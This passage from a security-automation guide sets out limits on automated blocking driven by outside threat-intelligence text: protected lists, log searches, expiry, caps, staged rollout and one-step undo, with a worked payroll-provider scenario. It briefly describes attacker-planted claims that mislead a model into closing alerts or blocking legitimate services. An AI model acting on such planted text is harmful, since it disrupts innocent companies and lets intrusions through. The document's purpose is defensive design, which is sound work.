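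When deciding whether to close an alert, a team could let outside text make a case more suspicious but never less. If a command line mentions an approved repair ticket, the program would have to find that ticket in the company's own records before the claim counted toward closing the alert. In Canale's simulation, fixed limits on what the model could close roughly halved the attacker's success rate, but a strict rule would leave analysts with more alerts to read.

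Tags are safe only if no other program acts on them. In the Deskhand example, a wrong label at one company led to a block at another. A team should classify an output by the most serious action it can trigger without further approval.

### Limits that make automation tolerable

An automatic block that passes the four questions can still be wrong. Several limits reduce the harm, and a policy might combine them like this, with numbers that are only examples:

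```
action           block one domain or address, own network only
never block      anything on a protected list, or a shared address
before blocking  search 90 days of own logs for normal use
lasts            4 hours, and only an analyst can extend it
cap              10 blocks an hour, 2 from any one source
stages           20 computers, then 200, then all
undo             one command removes the entry and all that came from it
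```

**Protected lists** contain items that a program must not block without asking. MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat intelligence, offers "warninglists" of values that commonly cause false alarms, such as public DNS resolvers, popular websites and large cloud companies' address ranges. Checking against such lists would catch the github.com and 1.1.1.1 entries that a simple extraction tool produced. The check works only if someone performs it, as Yandex learned when Russian providers ignored the regulator's list.

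A small company, such as a payroll provider with a few hundred customers, will probably never appear on a public list, so each organisation needs its own list of the suppliers, banks and other services it depends on. A match with a protected entry should go to a person for review rather than be treated as safe, because criminals use popular hosting services too.

**A search of past traffic** can find dependencies that nobody listed. If 37 staff computers have connected to an address every payday, a sudden claim that it controls malware should be checked. The same search can mislead if attackers were already on the network. Papermoth contacts its server once a minute, so on an infected network that server would look like a regularly used service. The SIEM and SOAR guidance similarly warns that a team recording what is normal on its network may include an existing intruder's activity. A history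 of use should therefore stop the automatic block and bring in an analyst, but it should not clear the address.

**A trial in alert-only mode** tests a new rule on live traffic without blocking anything. On a working day, the Ledgerwren rule would fail within minutes because it would raise an alert for every accountant. Rare events are harder to catch, since a one-week trial has less than a one-in-four chance of including a monthly payday. If the company still has its old logs, searching them is quicker and covers a longer period. For organisations new to detection, the agencies suggest keeping administrative and security logs for at least a year and other contextual logs for 90 days. Ninety days of logs would include about three paydays.

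**Expiry** limits how long a mistake lasts. In the earlier example, the payroll company lost 1,800 network-days of access over nine days. If every block had ended after four hours, it would have lost about 33 network-days. But attackers can also wait out a four-hour block. A short expiry gives an analyst time to look at the evidence, so it achieves little if nobody looks. It also fails if the program renews the block because the log shows connections that the block itself refused.

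**Caps on actions per hour** matter most when one faulty rule matches many machines. If the Ledgerwren rule could isolate computers and had no cap, it might disconnect all 60 accountants' computers within seconds. A cap of five an hour would limit that to five in the first hour. But in a real outbreak on 60 computers, the same cap would leave 55 infected machines connected for that hour, so the program should alert a person who can raise the cap when it is reached. An attacker might also use up the cap on decoys before starting the real attack. A lower cap on the actions triggered by each source makes this harder, at least for an attacker with only one blog.

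**Staged release** sends an action to a few computers first. It would have greatly limited the damage at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, whose faulty files caused obvious crashes and errors. A false address is less obvious. Suppose a company has 2,000 computers, 37 of which use the payroll service, and it chooses the first 20 at random. The chance that none of the 37 is among them is about 69%:

```
(1 − 37/2,000)^20 = about 0.69
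```

Even if one is, its user may not connect until payday. A team could improve its chances by including someone from each department, including accounts, in the first group. The guidance on agents recommends a different kind of staging, in which a company gradually gives an agent more access and autonomy and takes some away after failures. This helps the company learn how often the agent errs, but an attacker could behave well during the early stages.

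**One-step reversal** depends on the provenance record, because the undo command has to find everything that came from the false claim. The agencies recommend being able to return an agent to an earlier version that worked. That stops the agent from repeating the mistake but doesn't remove the blocks it has already made. The undo command also must not depend on anything that an automatic action could disable, such as the administrator's account or the remote-support program Deskhand. A team can practise by timing the reversal of a harmless test block.

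### One false entry under these limits

Suppose several companies use the policy above and read the Papermoth post, with its false claim about the payroll company's address, at 02:15. The address belongs to that company alone, so the rule on shared addresses doesn't apply. What happens next depends on each company's relationship with the payroll company:

| Check | Long-standing customer | Customer since last week | Not a customer |
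| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public protected lists | No match | No match | No match |
| Company's own protected list | **Stops here:** "payroll provider" | No match, because nobody has added it yet | No match |
| Search of 90 days of logs | Would also stop it: 37 computers | No connections yet | No connections |
| Hourly caps | Not reached | Within both limits | Within both limits |
| First 20 computers | Not reached | No errors at night | No errors at night |
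| Result | An analyst decides | Block ends by 06:17 | Block ends by 06:17 |

The long-standing customer has two chances to catch the error before anything happens. If its finance department forgot to list the payroll company, the log search would still find the connections. The analyst would then see that the claim rests on one blog post and that no scanner supports it.

The new customer has neither protection. Its block does no harm because it ends before the working day. If the post had appeared at nine o'clock on payday, the block could have delayed wages for up to four hours, or until somebody complained and an analyst reversed it. None of the automatic limits prevents this. The purchasing department could reduce the risk by adding each new supplier to the protected list when it signs the contract.

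The company that is not a customer loses nothing by blocking the address, so it has little reason to discover the mistake. It could still do the most damage if it publishes a threat feed. Under the first table, an analyst must approve the address before the company publishes it. This check could well fail, since about half of the analysts in Microsoft's trial accepted a planted false accusation. If it does, an end date in the published record would limit the harm at recipients whose software applies it, and recipients with their own protected lists could still reject the entry.

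The same limits also delay some correct blocks. In the same run, the program blocks files-depot.example within minutes because the domain is nine days old and nobody at the company uses it. It does not block 203.0.113.45, the real command-and-control server, because 140 other websites share that address. An infected laptop could keep contacting the server until an analyst decides whether to block the address, unless the program isolates the laptop, which it can do at once for a single ordinary computer.

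The limits would give almost no protection if the attackers had published a post calling files-depot.example harmless. Protected lists, caps and expiry all restrict actions, and a program that relied on this post would not act. The company would have to apply the rule that outside text can't clear anything suspicious, and give any exception an end date so that somebody has to justify renewing it.
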